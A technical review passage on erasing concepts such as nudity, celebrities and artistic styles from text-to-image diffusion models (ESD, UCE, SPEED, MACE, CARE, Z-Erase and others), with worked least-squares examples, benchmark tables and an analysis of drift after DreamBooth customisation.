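The network being trained makes both predictions, so no frozen copy has to be kept in memory. Since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", Kumari and colleagues also train on the cat pictures with their original captions to preserve ordinary cats, much as DreamBooth preserves other dogs. A simpler version replaces the anchor prediction with the noise actually added, which amounts to ordinary training on cat pictures with false captions. It learned more slowly and harmed related concepts more. The researchers also tried maximising the training loss on pictures of the target, but the model gradually began to produce noise. Concept Ablation takes about five minutes per concept.

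Kumari and colleagues recommend an anchor that is similar to the target or a broader category that includes it. A later study of the method, *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), supports this: the method worked less well when the target was far from its anchor. But with a nearby anchor, according to *All but One* (2023), the change leaks to other concepts close to the target. *All but One* also criticises ESD for sometimes turning the target into something completely unrelated. This is plausible because ESD's loss names no replacement. *All but One* proposes a competing method, however, so its criticism of both methods is hardly neutral.

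The empty prompt is another possible anchor. Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD) uses it because its developers suspected that ESD's guidance term makes training unstable. Setting $\eta=0$ in the ESD formula gives the same target.

Some concepts have no obvious anchor. For memorised images, Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT for prompts with similar content, but many of these also reproduced the image. They therefore used the prompts that reproduced it most often as additional targets and those that reproduced it least often as anchors. Nudity has no natural broader category that is safe, so Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculate an anchor in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. They subtract the text encoder's output for "woman in the apartment" from its output for "naked woman in the apartment", and do the same for other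 such pairs. This gives a direction for nudity, which they subtract from the encoding of a nude prompt to get the anchor.

*Forget-Me-Not* (2024) needs no anchor. It trains the model to minimize the cross-attention scores of the target's tokens, so the image depends less on those tokens and more on the rest of the prompt. This suits a concept that the prompt names, but it is less clear how it would help when a prompt produces a nude image without mentioning nudity.

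### Choosing where to store the change

Any of these targets can be used to train different sets of weights. Kumari and colleagues tried training the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, the whole U-Net, and only the embedding of the concept's name. When they trained only the embedding, a small misspelling such as "Van Gough" or "Nemoo" brought the concept back. Training the cross-attention matrices was robust to such misspellings, although it affected related concepts slightly more.

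*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes several methods that store the change elsewhere. SPM uses a one-dimensional adapter, similar to a rank-1 LoRA, which users can transfer to other diffusion models. Receler also trains small adapters, designed especially to resist attempts to get around the erasure. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the CLIP text encoder by adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model on those too. This takes more computation than erasing one fixed name.

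An edited text encoder works in any model that uses the same encoder, which Kim and Qi consider an advantage over editing the U-Net. The edited encoder does not help with FLUX.2, which uses a large language model to encode the prompt.

Changing the encoder can also affect every prompt. Lee and colleagues trained CLIP's first block so that its output for nude prompts moved towards random numbers. On 931 I2P prompts, the share of nude images fell from 24.8% to 0.75%. But the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187, which means the images no longer matched their prompts well. Early blocks process features that many words share. Their proposed method, HiRM, also changes only the first block but calculates the loss at the last, where the encoder has combined these features into a complete meaning. They report that the edited encoder also works without further training in FLUX.1,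 which uses CLIP alongside T5.

### Erasure in newer transformers

EraseAnything adapts erasure to FLUX by training a LoRA. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything's erasing loss as the ESD formula applied to velocities, plus a penalty on attention to the target's tokens, much like Forget-Me-Not's. Another part of EraseAnything's training protects unrelated concepts.

Z-Image, a model with 6 billion weights, is harder to edit. It uses the same matrices for text and image tokens in every layer, whereas FLUX.1 does so only in its later ones. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning with ESD or EraseAnything made Z-Image produce noise. Blocking attention to the target's token removed the concept, but typing "Applee" instead of "Apple" brought it back.

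Their solution is to apply a LoRA only to the text tokens. If $H_{\text{img}}$ and $H_{\text{txt}}$ are the inputs for the two kinds of token, a layer computes

$$H'_{\text{img}}=H_{\text{img}}W,\qquad H'_{\text{txt}}=H_{\text{txt}}\,(W+\Delta W)$$

Image tokens still pass through the original matrix $W$, so training can't directly damage how the model processes them. However, this makes the erasure easy to undo. Merging $\Delta W$ into $W$ would change the image tokens too, so the released files must still contain $W$. A user who applies $W$ to the text tokens as well recovers the base model.

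Z-Erase combines the ESD target, an attention penalty, and a preservation loss that keeps predictions for the empty prompt and unrelated prompts close to the base model's. After each step, the program checks the preservation loss. If it has risen by more than a set tolerance, the program gives it more weight, and otherwise it lets the erasure proceed more strongly. In a test with I2P, Jiang and colleagues measured what each part contributes (lower is better in both columns):

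| Loss used on Z-Image Turbo | Exposed body parts | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 649 | 26.33 |
| ESD target | 206 | 29.65 |
| ESD target and attention penalty | 148 | 30.04 |
| ESD target and preservation | 235 | 26.42 |
| All three | 161 | 26.46 |

The preservation loss recovers nearly all the lost quality and weakens the erasure only a little. With the same text-only restriction, EraseAnything left 294 body parts and ESD-u left 362. Ziv and Sharif found the opposite order on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where ESD did better after a search for good settings. Some of Z-Erase's developers also worked on EraseAnything, so differences in tuning may matter as much as the methods. ESD-u's 44% drop is also much smaller than the 83% drop in the original test, although that test used a different model and counted images instead of body parts.

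Z-Erase's results were less convincing for concepts other than nudity. When it erased 50 celebrities, their CLIP-based recognition score fell from 33.9 to 23.5, but the score for 50 others it was meant to preserve also fell, from 32.2 to 28.3. For ten objects and similar concepts, including churches, the score for the erased concept fell only from 24.7 to 23.1. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless call the method consistently effective across categories.

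### Models that need only a few steps

Developers often release a fast version of a generator that needs one to four steps instead of dozens. They make it by distillation, training a "student" to do in a few large steps what the original model, the "teacher", does in many small ones. Ziv and Sharif found that students produced more nudity than their teachers even before any erasure, and that erasure worked less well on them. After erasure with ESD, NudeNet flagged nudity in 15.0% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, compared with 8.2% for its teacher. EraseAnything reduced Turbo's rate only from 32.3% to 29.9%.

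Training for speed and training for erasure do not seem to conflict directly. Ziv and Sharif compared the weight changes required by each and found them almost unrelated. They suspect two other causes. The first is that heavily distilled models react more strongly to small changes in their weights or inputs. Compared with a full-step model of the same family, Turbo reacts about twice as strongly and FLUX Schnell four to five times as strongly. The second is that many students learn to imitate the teacher's guided output, so their prompted prediction already includes guidance. If the teacher predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and the guidance scale is 3.5, the student's prompted prediction would be about 0.55. ESD would then take the difference of 0.35 as the direction of the concept, where the teacher's difference is 0.1. A smaller $\eta$ could correct the size, but Ziv and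 Sharif found that the direction changes too.

Training an erasing LoRA on the teacher and loading it into the student worked better than erasing the student directly, but this requires access to the teacher. For developers who have only the student, Ziv and Sharif propose DICE, which makes two changes:

- It generates a finished picture of the concept with the student and mixes it with noise, instead of stopping the student partway. This gives training images like those used in distillation.
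- It keeps the edited model's other outputs close to the student's own, because the usual flow-matching target no longer describes a distilled model.

In the DICE paper's own test on FLUX Schnell, DICE reduced the rate of nudity to 4.6%, while none of the earlier methods tested got below 16.1%.

The number of steps also matters for a full-step model. After erasure with EraseAnything, FLUX Dev produced nudity for 8.2% of the explicit prompts at its default 50 steps and for 10.0% at 16 steps. Developers should test an erasure at the lowest number of steps that users are likely to choose.

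### Adding reference images

A single word may not cover everything people want removed. A model with "gun" erased may still draw "a futuristic plasma rifle". *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TICoE, a method for Stable Diffusion that keeps ESD's loss but widens the target in two ways. First, GPT-5 writes varied descriptions of the concept, and each training step uses a random blend of their encodings, so that training also covers meanings between the descriptions. Second, the base model generates pictures of the concept, and a small added transformer processes them at three sizes and passes the result to the U-Net during training.

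All the methods Li and colleagues tested removed guns from most images made with ordinary prompts. They then used UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for wording that brings the concept back. It succeeded in 20% of cases against ESD, 10% against Co-Erasing (an earlier method that also uses pictures), and 2% against TICoE. Using pictures can also make an erasure too broad, because the model may learn to avoid anything with a similar shape. Co-Erasing damaged images of cameras and phones much more than ESD did, while TICoE left them almost unchanged.

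The varied descriptions in TICoE seem to matter more than the processing of the pictures. The attack succeeded in 38% of cases without the descriptions and 16% without the transformer for the pictures, compared with 2% for the final version. But the success rate also varied oddly with the number of descriptions, from 12% with 20 to 20% with 40 and 22% with 50, so the 2% may be partly luck. Li and colleagues tested TICoE only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, so its advantage on newer transformers is unknown.

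## Removing a concept with a calculated weight edit

ESD takes about 1,000 training steps to erase one concept. Some of its developers soon found a way to calculate the new weights directly, in under a minute. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called UCE. It recalculates the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the encoded prompt into keys and values.

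### The least-squares problem

The user supplies a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. Each concept to erase also needs a new output $v^*$. For an artist's style, this is the output that the original matrix gives for "art", and for nudity it is the output for an empty prompt. UCE then chooses the matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c\in E}\|W'c-v^*_c\|^2+\sum_{c\in P}\|W'c-Wc\|^2$$

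where

- $W$ is the original matrix, either $W_K$ or $W_V$;
- $c$ is the embedding of a concept, taken at its last token if the name has several;
- $v^*_c$ is the new output for a concept to erase.

The first sum measures how far the erased concepts are from their new outputs, and the second how far the preserved ones have moved. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c\in E}(W'c-v^*_c)\,c^{\top}+\sum_{c\in P}(W'c-Wc)\,c^{\top}=0$$

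Moving the terms without $W'$ to the right gives

$$W'M=\sum_{c\in E}v^*_c\,c^{\top}+\sum_{c\in P}Wc\,c^{\top},\qquad M=\sum_{c\in E}c\,c^{\top}+\sum_{c\in P}c\,c^{\top}$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $M$ gives the solution:

$$W'=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}v^*_c\,c^{\top}+\sum_{c\in P}Wc\,c^{\top}\Big)M^{-1}$$

$M$ has an inverse only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the space. UCE therefore adds one preserved vector along each coordinate axis. TIME, an earlier method, used only such axis vectors, so it limited all changes equally and could not give a particular concept extra protection.

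### A worked example

Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every output equals its input. The concept to erase is $e=(1,0)$, and its new output is $(0,1)$. A related concept is $n=(0.8,0.6)$ and an unrelated one is $u=(0,1)$.

Suppose the preserve list contains only $u$. Then $M=ee^{\top}+uu^{\top}$ is the identity, and

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'e=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W'n=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1.4\end{pmatrix},\quad W'u=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

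The target's output changes by $(-1,1)$, as intended, and the output for $u$ stays the same. But the output for $n$ changes by $(-0.8,0.8)$, 80% of the target's change, although the edit wasn't meant to affect it.

The obvious remedy is to add $n$ to the preserve list. This gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&1.36\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.68&-0.24\\-0.24&0.82\end{pmatrix},\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\1.48&1.36\end{pmatrix}M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.24\\0.68&0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

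The outputs are now $W'e=(0.32,0.68)$, $W'n=(0.4,1)$ and $W'u=(0.24,0.76)$. As shares of the intended move:

| Preserve list | Target $e$ | Related $n$ | Unrelated $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| $u$ and $n$ | 68% | 40% | −24% |

Preserving $n$ halves the damage to it, but leaves the erasure incomplete and pushes $u$ in the opposite direction, even though $u$ is still on the list. This happens because the formula minimises only the sum of the squared errors, which falls by half.

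With a single target, the general solution simplifies to

$$W'c=Wc+s(c)\,(v^*-We),\qquad s(c)=e^{\top}M^{-1}c$$

Every embedding $c$ moves in the same direction, by a share $s(c)$ that depends on how much it overlaps with the target. This overlap is useful if $c$ represents a synonym or misspelling of the target, but harmful if it represents a different character who should stay in the model. Only the preserve list separates these cases in the formula.

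The conflict is especially severe in two dimensions because $e$ is a combination of the other two vectors ($e=1.25n-0.75u$), so a matrix that leaves $n$ and $u$ in place must also leave $e$ in place. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses embeddings of 768 numbers, so one name's embedding need not be a combination of two others, and conflicts are milder. Some conflict remains because names of similar things have overlapping embeddings, the axis vectors also limit the change, and a long enough preserve list eventually covers all 768 dimensions.

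### What UCE achieves

On the same ten object classes used to test ESD, UCE reduced recognition of the erased class to 2.6% on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD. Recognition of the other nine classes was 79.8%, compared with 63.2% for ESD and 78.2% for the base model. UCE's preserve list named no concepts in this test, so ordinary objects apparently overlap too little for erasing one to do much harm to the others. UCE also removed whole churches, unlike ESD.

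Gandikota and colleagues then erased growing numbers of artists, chosen from 1,000, and preserved all the rest. They generated images from ordinary captions and measured the CLIP score, FID, and LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look, here the ones that the base and edited models make from the same noise:

| Artists erased | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
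| 10 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

Erasing up to about 100 artists changes the pictures, but they remain good. Erasing 500 badly damages the model. This test doesn't give a general limit on the number of erasures, because the preserve list shrinks from 1,000 artists to none as the erase list grows. In a separate test, Gandikota and colleagues erased only ten artists but still had to preserve about 500 others to keep artists on neither list almost unchanged.

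The same equation can correct a bias if $v^*$ is the output for "doctor" shifted slightly towards "female". The size of the shift needed differs between professions, so the program generates test images, counts men and women, and repeats the edit until the ratio is close to even. For doctors, the deviation from an equal split fell from 78% to 20%, or from a ratio of about 89:11 to 60:40. Across 35 professions, the deviation fell from 67% to 22%.

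### SPEED: restricting the directions of change

UCE balances erasure against preservation, whereas SPEED allows only changes that have no effect on the preserved concepts. SPEED requires $\Delta c=0$ for every embedding $c$ on the preserve list, where $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix. To find such changes, the program splits the preserved embeddings into independent directions and confines $\Delta$ to the null space, the directions in which none of the embeddings has any component.

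In the worked example, if only $u$ is on the list, SPEED gives the same result as UCE, apart from a small penalty on the size of the change. If both $u$ and $n$ are on the list, no free direction remains, so $e$ cannot move. The same would happen in a real model with a long list. Li and colleagues collected 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles to preserve, more than enough to fill 768 dimensions.

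SPEED gives the edit more usable directions in two ways. First, it lets the edit use directions in which the preserved embeddings have only a tiny component, so the preservation is approximate. Second, it shortens the list of concepts to preserve. It calculates how far the erasure would move each concept if nothing were preserved, and drops those that would move less than average. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts to protect close variations as well.

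Dropping concepts is risky, as the example shows. With nothing preserved, the edit moves $n$ and leaves $u$ alone, so the program keeps $n$ on the list and drops $u$. But an edit that sends $e$ all the way to its new output without moving $n$ shifts $u$ by −133%. The program missed this because it tested $u$ with a different edit from the one it finally made. This does not seem to cause much harm in practice. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, adding the filter improved FID on ordinary captions from 24.95 to 20.57.

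The filter and the added variations matter more than the null-space restriction. Averaged over four other painters, FID was 50.4 with the restriction alone, worse than UCE's 44.5, and 29.4 with the complete method.

SPEED also keeps the outputs exactly the same for the empty prompt and for the token that starts every prompt. This is a sensible precaution because guidance uses the unprompted prediction.

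Li and colleagues justify their approach with a proof that UCE always causes some error in the preserved concepts. This claim is too strong, because the worked example with only $u$ preserved meets the proof's conditions and $u$ does not move, even with axis vectors added. One step of the proof uses the smallest non-zero singular value of a matrix as a lower bound, which fails when the matrix sends some directions to zero. A weaker claim is enough to justify their approach. Real embeddings overlap, so UCE usually moves the preserved concepts a little, and these errors can add up over many erasures.

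### MACE: combining calculation with training

UCE and SPEED change how the model responds to a concept's name. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, point out that the other words in the prompt carry the concept too, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. They replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the token that ends the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE therefore works in three stages:

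1. A least-squares edit like UCE's changes the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the other words get the keys and values that they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead.
2. A separate LoRA for each concept deals with the name itself. The base model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation tool marks where it appears. Training then reduces the attention that these areas pay to the name.
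3. A final least-squares calculation combines all the LoRAs in one matrix. For each name, it aims at the output that the name's own LoRA produces, while holding preserved concepts in place.

The LoRA training concentrates on noise levels 200 to 400 out of 1,000, where the image is already fairly clear. Early in generation, a portrait of Paul Walker is only a vague face that could also become Paul Wesley, so a change then could affect portraits of everyone called Paul.

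An equally weighted sum of 100 LoRAs would apply each at 1% of its strength. The last stage avoids this dilution, but its calculation has the same form as UCE's, so overlapping names can still require conflicting changes to the matrix.

### Erasing a hundred people

Li and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. A face-recognition program then checked how often it could identify the erased people and 100 others. The results for 10 and 100 erasures, in that order, were:

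| Method | Erased people recognised | Others recognised | FID, ordinary captions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% / 90% | 90% / 90% | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 61% / 43% | 78% / 59% | 42 / 235 | 900 / 9,000 |
| UCE | 0.2% / 0% | 71% / 21% | 84 / 185 | 1.5 / 2.1 |
| MACE | 1.6% / 4.8% | 88% / 80% | 37 / 50 | 207 / 1,736 |
| SPEED | 1.8% / 5.9% | 89% / 86% | 30 / 45 | 3.8 / 5.0 |

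UCE is the fastest and removes the targets most completely, but after 100 erasures the model can hardly draw anyone else. Its CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5, so its images barely matched the prompts. MACE and SPEED avoid this damage. SPEED preserves slightly more than MACE and erases slightly less, but its main advantage over MACE is that it runs much faster.

This collapse conflicts with UCE's own test, in which erasing 100 artists did little harm. The preserve lists may explain part of the difference, since the artist test protected 900 other artists and the celebrity test has only 100 names to protect. Faces may also overlap more than painting styles do. Because the same formula gave such different results for 100 erasures, a developer can't rely on a limit published for one kind of concept when erasing another.

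The 100 "others" in the table are also the names on the preserve list, so their recognition rate measures how well a method protects listed people and is weak evidence about unlisted celebrities. The FID column is a better guide to unlisted content, although ordinary captions rarely name celebrities. A more direct test is to leave some names close to the target off the preserve list and check those. Independent benchmarks such as *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also test UCE and MACE for damage to unlisted content.

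### Calculated edits and nudity

An edit that preserves other concepts well can still erase its target weakly. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) lists SDXL results for 142 I2P prompts. The NudeNet detector flagged 59 images from the base model, 51 after SPEED and 37 after UCE. SPACE, a newer calculated edit that changes fewer weights, left 16. The detector also counts bare feet, bellies and armpits, but the pattern is similar for exposed female breasts alone, with 21 detections before editing, 16 after SPEED, 13 after UCE and 3 after SPACE. These figures come from SPACE's developers, who had an interest in the outcome.

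Nudity is probably harder to remove than a celebrity because many I2P prompts never name it. Under the formula for $s(c)$, a calculated edit moves an embedding only as far as it overlaps with the concept's name. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test, UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, but it changed ordinary images much less, with an LPIPS of 0.12 against 0.23.

### Preservation by construction

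*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, July 2026) presents CARE, a method that goes further in building preservation into the edit itself. CARE works at inference time, changing the values in cross-attention and leaving all the weight matrices unchanged. Although it isn't a weight edit, it is relevant here because it addresses the conflict in the worked example and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

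CARE builds on AdaVD, which takes the value vector $v$ of each token and removes the part that points in the direction of the target's value $t$. That direction also contains features the target shares with other concepts, such as the general look of a cartoon character. CARE therefore records the values of a few concepts to keep, six by default, and calculates a different direction:

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1m B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d^{\top}v}{d^{\top}d}\,d$$

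where

- the $m$ rows of $B$ are the values of the concepts to keep;
- $\gamma$ sets the balance, with a large $\gamma$ giving the same result as AdaVD and a small one protecting the kept concepts more;
- $\delta$ is a gate that is close to zero unless $v$ is similar to $t$.

As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes the part of $t$ at right angles to all the kept values. In that limit, $d^{\top}v$ is zero for any token whose value is a combination of the kept values, so the edit is guaranteed to leave that token unchanged. In the worked example with $n$ as the only kept concept, $d$ points along $(0.6,-0.8)$. With the gate fully open, $n$ is unchanged and $e$ becomes $0.8n$, which is only the part it shares with $n$. But $u$ would become $0.6n$. The guarantee does not cover $u$, so preserving it depends on the gate staying nearly shut.

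The guarantee applies to very few prompts. At each layer and token position, six recorded values span at most six directions out of hundreds. A kept name generally gives different values in a new sentence, because the text encoder mixes in the other words. Including "Pikachu" on the list therefore does not ensure that every picture of Pikachu stays the same.

The version that Upman and colleagues tested also lacks the exact guarantee, because it uses a $\gamma$ of 0.2 or 0.5. Smaller values brought the method closer to the guarantee but stopped it from erasing the concept. When the target was Bruce Lee, the CLIP score for his name was about 31 in the base model, 30 with $\gamma$ at 0.05 or 0.1, and 17 at 0.2. The model could therefore still generate him at the two lowest settings. Because the score drops suddenly between 0.1 and 0.2, $\gamma$ is a less gradual control than its description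 as a dial suggests.

CARE nevertheless preserved other concepts well in tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing Bruce Lee with CARE changed images of Tom Cruise by an FID of 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD and 71 for MACE. Erasing Snoopy changed images of Mickey Mouse by an FID of 4.4. In a similar test, Li and colleagues found 23.4 for SPEED and 24.9 for UCE, which suggests that a gate at generation time protects other concepts better than a fixed matrix can. The comparison is rough because the number of generation steps differed and Upman and colleagues tested neither SPEED nor UCE. CARE adds only 0.7% to the time per image.

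CARE's erasure was weaker when it had several targets. When it removed Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 22.6, whereas AdaVD brought it down to 19.9. The choice of concepts to keep also affects the results. Choosing ones closely related to Bruce Lee weakened the erasure and, surprisingly, made preservation worse.

One set of figures casts doubt on the preservation results. When only Snoopy was removed, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 27.3 to 22.7 (AdaVD left it unchanged), but the FID of 7.4 indicates the images had hardly changed. When Snoopy and Mickey were both removed, the FID was practically the same and the CLIP score was back at 27.2. Nearly unchanged images should match their prompts about as well as before, so one of these measurements may be wrong. Upman and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

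## Checking what an added subject changed elsewhere

UCE and SPEED calculate a weight change from a list that includes concepts to preserve. Someone who trains a model on photographs of a dog usually has no such list. The prior-preservation loss protects other dogs, but nothing in the training refers to cows, beaches or the many other things people ask for, and images of those can change too. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows an example from a model that had learned several subjects in turn, including a dog. Given a later prompt for a horse that didn't mention the dog, the model produced a horse that looked like the dog.

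### Why a few photographs affect other prompts

All prompts share the same weights. Take a single layer with the weight matrix $W$. During a training step on a dog photograph, the layer receives the input $x$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\mu$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=-\mu\,g\,x^{\top}$$

Another prompt later sends a different input, $x'$, through the same layer. The output for that input changes by

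$$\Delta W\,x'=-\mu\,(x^{\top}x')\,g$$

The output stays the same only if $x^{\top}x'=0$, which means that the two inputs are at right angles. Otherwise it moves in the direction that improved the prediction for the dog, and it moves further the more the inputs overlap. (Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each step, so the formula is not exact for them, but they take no account of other prompts either.)

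In Stable Diffusion 1.x, every prompt starts with the same token, which has the same embedding whatever words follow. Training that changes $W_K$ or $W_V$ can therefore change that token's key or value for all prompts, including the empty one used for guidance. SPEED keeps the output for this token fixed, but DreamBooth and ordinary LoRA training do not.

A low rank doesn't prevent any of this. A rank-one adapter adds the matrix $b\,a^{\top}$, so the output for an input $x$ changes by

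$$(b\,a^{\top})\,x=(a^{\top}x)\,b$$

An adapter's rank limits the directions in which outputs can move, but not which prompts the change affects. Here the adapter adds $(a^{\top}x)\,b$ to the layer's output, so it changes the output for every input $x$ with $a^{\top}x\neq0$. For example, let $a=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and let the training input be $(1,0)$. The output for the training input changes by $0.6\,b$, but the output for another input, $(0.8,\,0.6)$, changes by more, $0.96\,b$. Only multiples of $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ keep the same output. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/32, or 3%, so the outputs for most unrelated inputs change slightly, and those for inputs that share features with the training images change more.

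The training loss depends only on predictions for the training captions, so it doesn't correct these side effects. If a step spoils the prediction for "a beach at sunset", that damage doesn't affect the loss, so later steps aren't guided to repair it.

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) provides some evidence that new training damages what a model learned earlier because both use the same weights. It used DreamBooth to teach subjects to models that can both generate images and answer questions about images, then trained those models on seven question-answering tasks. The later training overwrote the subjects in proportion to how much of the network image generation and question answering shared.

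### From changed predictions to changed images

How much do the images change if the noise predictions change? Two results together give an upper limit. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, proved that the divergence between the final images of two models is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, showed that the divergence at each step is a squared difference between the two models' predictions. For a prompt $c$, this gives

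$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t} w_t\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\,\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

where

- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero if they are identical;
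- $\theta$ are the base model's weights and $\theta'$ the changed ones;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the unfinished images $x_t$ that the changed model produces for $c$;
- $w_t$ depends only on the noise schedule.

Both models start from the same kind of random noise. At each step, both draw the next image from a normal distribution with the same spread $\sigma_t$, and only the centre depends on the predicted noise. The divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their centres, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. These divergences add up to the divergence between the whole sequences of images, and the divergence between the final images can't be larger than that.

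The bound shows that if the changed model predicts almost the same noise as the base model at every step for some prompt, it will generate almost the same range of images for that prompt. The bound applies to each prompt separately. DreamBooth's loss controls only the predictions for "a [V] dog" and "a dog", so it doesn't limit how much the predictions for "a beach" change. With guidance, the bound applies to the combined prediction. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives a similar formula for flow matching, with velocities in place of noise. Kumari and colleagues used the same relation for the opposite purpose, deriving Concept Ablation's loss from it to make the images for "Grumpy Cat" match those for "cat".

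The bound is too loose to be much use as a guarantee. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers. If the two predictions differ by only 0.01 in each number at all 1,000 steps of the original schedule, the sum is about 16, and two distributions with that divergence can have almost nothing in common. Finding out how much the images changed requires generating them.

### Drift in twenty customised models

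Laria and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They taught it ten subjects separately, each from about five images: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bike and a car. They trained each subject with both DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, which gave them 20 changed models. For all of them, they used LoRA versions of the training scripts and the prior-preservation loss with 200 generated images.

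In their first test, they took 10,000 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, most of them unrelated to the ten subjects. They ran each prompt on the base model and the changed models with the same seed, the number that determines the random starting noise, so an unchanged model would have produced identical pictures. After DreamBooth, almost every prompt gave a somewhat different picture. For a small share of prompts, the content, colours and composition all changed, and the picture no longer matched the prompt.

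A picture can change without getting worse. Laria and colleagues found similar shifts after concept erasure and after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. They conclude that modifying the weights in any way causes forgetting. But many people use quantized models without noticing a loss, so the result may also mean that comparing pictures from the same seed detects harmless changes. Their other tests are better evidence of damage.

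One of these measures semantic drift, in which the model confuses one kind of thing with another. A diffusion model can classify a photograph if a program adds noise to it and lets the model predict that noise several times, each time with a different class name as the prompt. The name that gives the smallest error is the model's answer. Laria and colleagues compared this accuracy before and after training, averaged over the ten subjects:

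| Dataset | Test images per class | Base model | DreamBooth | Custom Diffusion | Worst class drop, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 81.6% | 75.9% | 80.0% | 32.4 points |
| STL10 | 50 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 18.6 points |
| Pets | 14 | 86.9% | 82.6% | 83.5% | 36.4 points |
| Food | 5 | 71.1% | 65.5% | 65.3% | 56.0 points |
| Flowers | 5 | 50.0% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 64.0 points |
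| ObjectNet | 5 | 28.5% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 56.0 points |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 58.0 points |

With DreamBooth, accuracy fell by more than four percentage points on four of the seven datasets. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy more than the LoRA version did, to 69.9% on CIFAR10. For some classes, accuracy fell far more than average. After training, for example, the model misclassified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops.

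The drops of around 60 points come from datasets with only five test images per class, where 60 points means three images. Flowers has 102 classes, so small random changes will cause a large drop in at least one of them. The CIFAR10 and STL10 figures are more trustworthy because those classes have 50 images each, and a drop of 32 points in one class is still serious when the average drop is under six. The test is also indirect, since a model that misclassifies photographs of vacuum cleaners might still draw them well.

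Appearance drift is a change in colours, textures or details while the object stays recognisable. A prompt for a car might still give a car, but of another make and against another background. To measure this drift, Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 18 everyday descriptions, such as "beach" and "chair", and for the empty prompt. They compared these with the base model's images using two measures. KID, like FID, measures the distance between two sets of images, and their new Color Drift Index measures the distance between two distributions of pixel colours. As a control, they compared two sets of images from the base model that differed only in their seeds. The colour index averaged 0.11 for the control and 0.56 after DreamBooth, and KID averaged 0.01 for the control and 1.41 after DreamBooth. Models trained with SVDiff and BOFT, which restrict the form of the weight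 change, drifted by similar amounts.

Images generated from the empty prompt changed as well, with a KID of 0.59 against 0.02 for the control, and guidance can spread this shift to any prompt. Features of the photographs also leaked into other images. For example, when the subject was photographed against a coloured background, that colour affected pictures of unrelated things.

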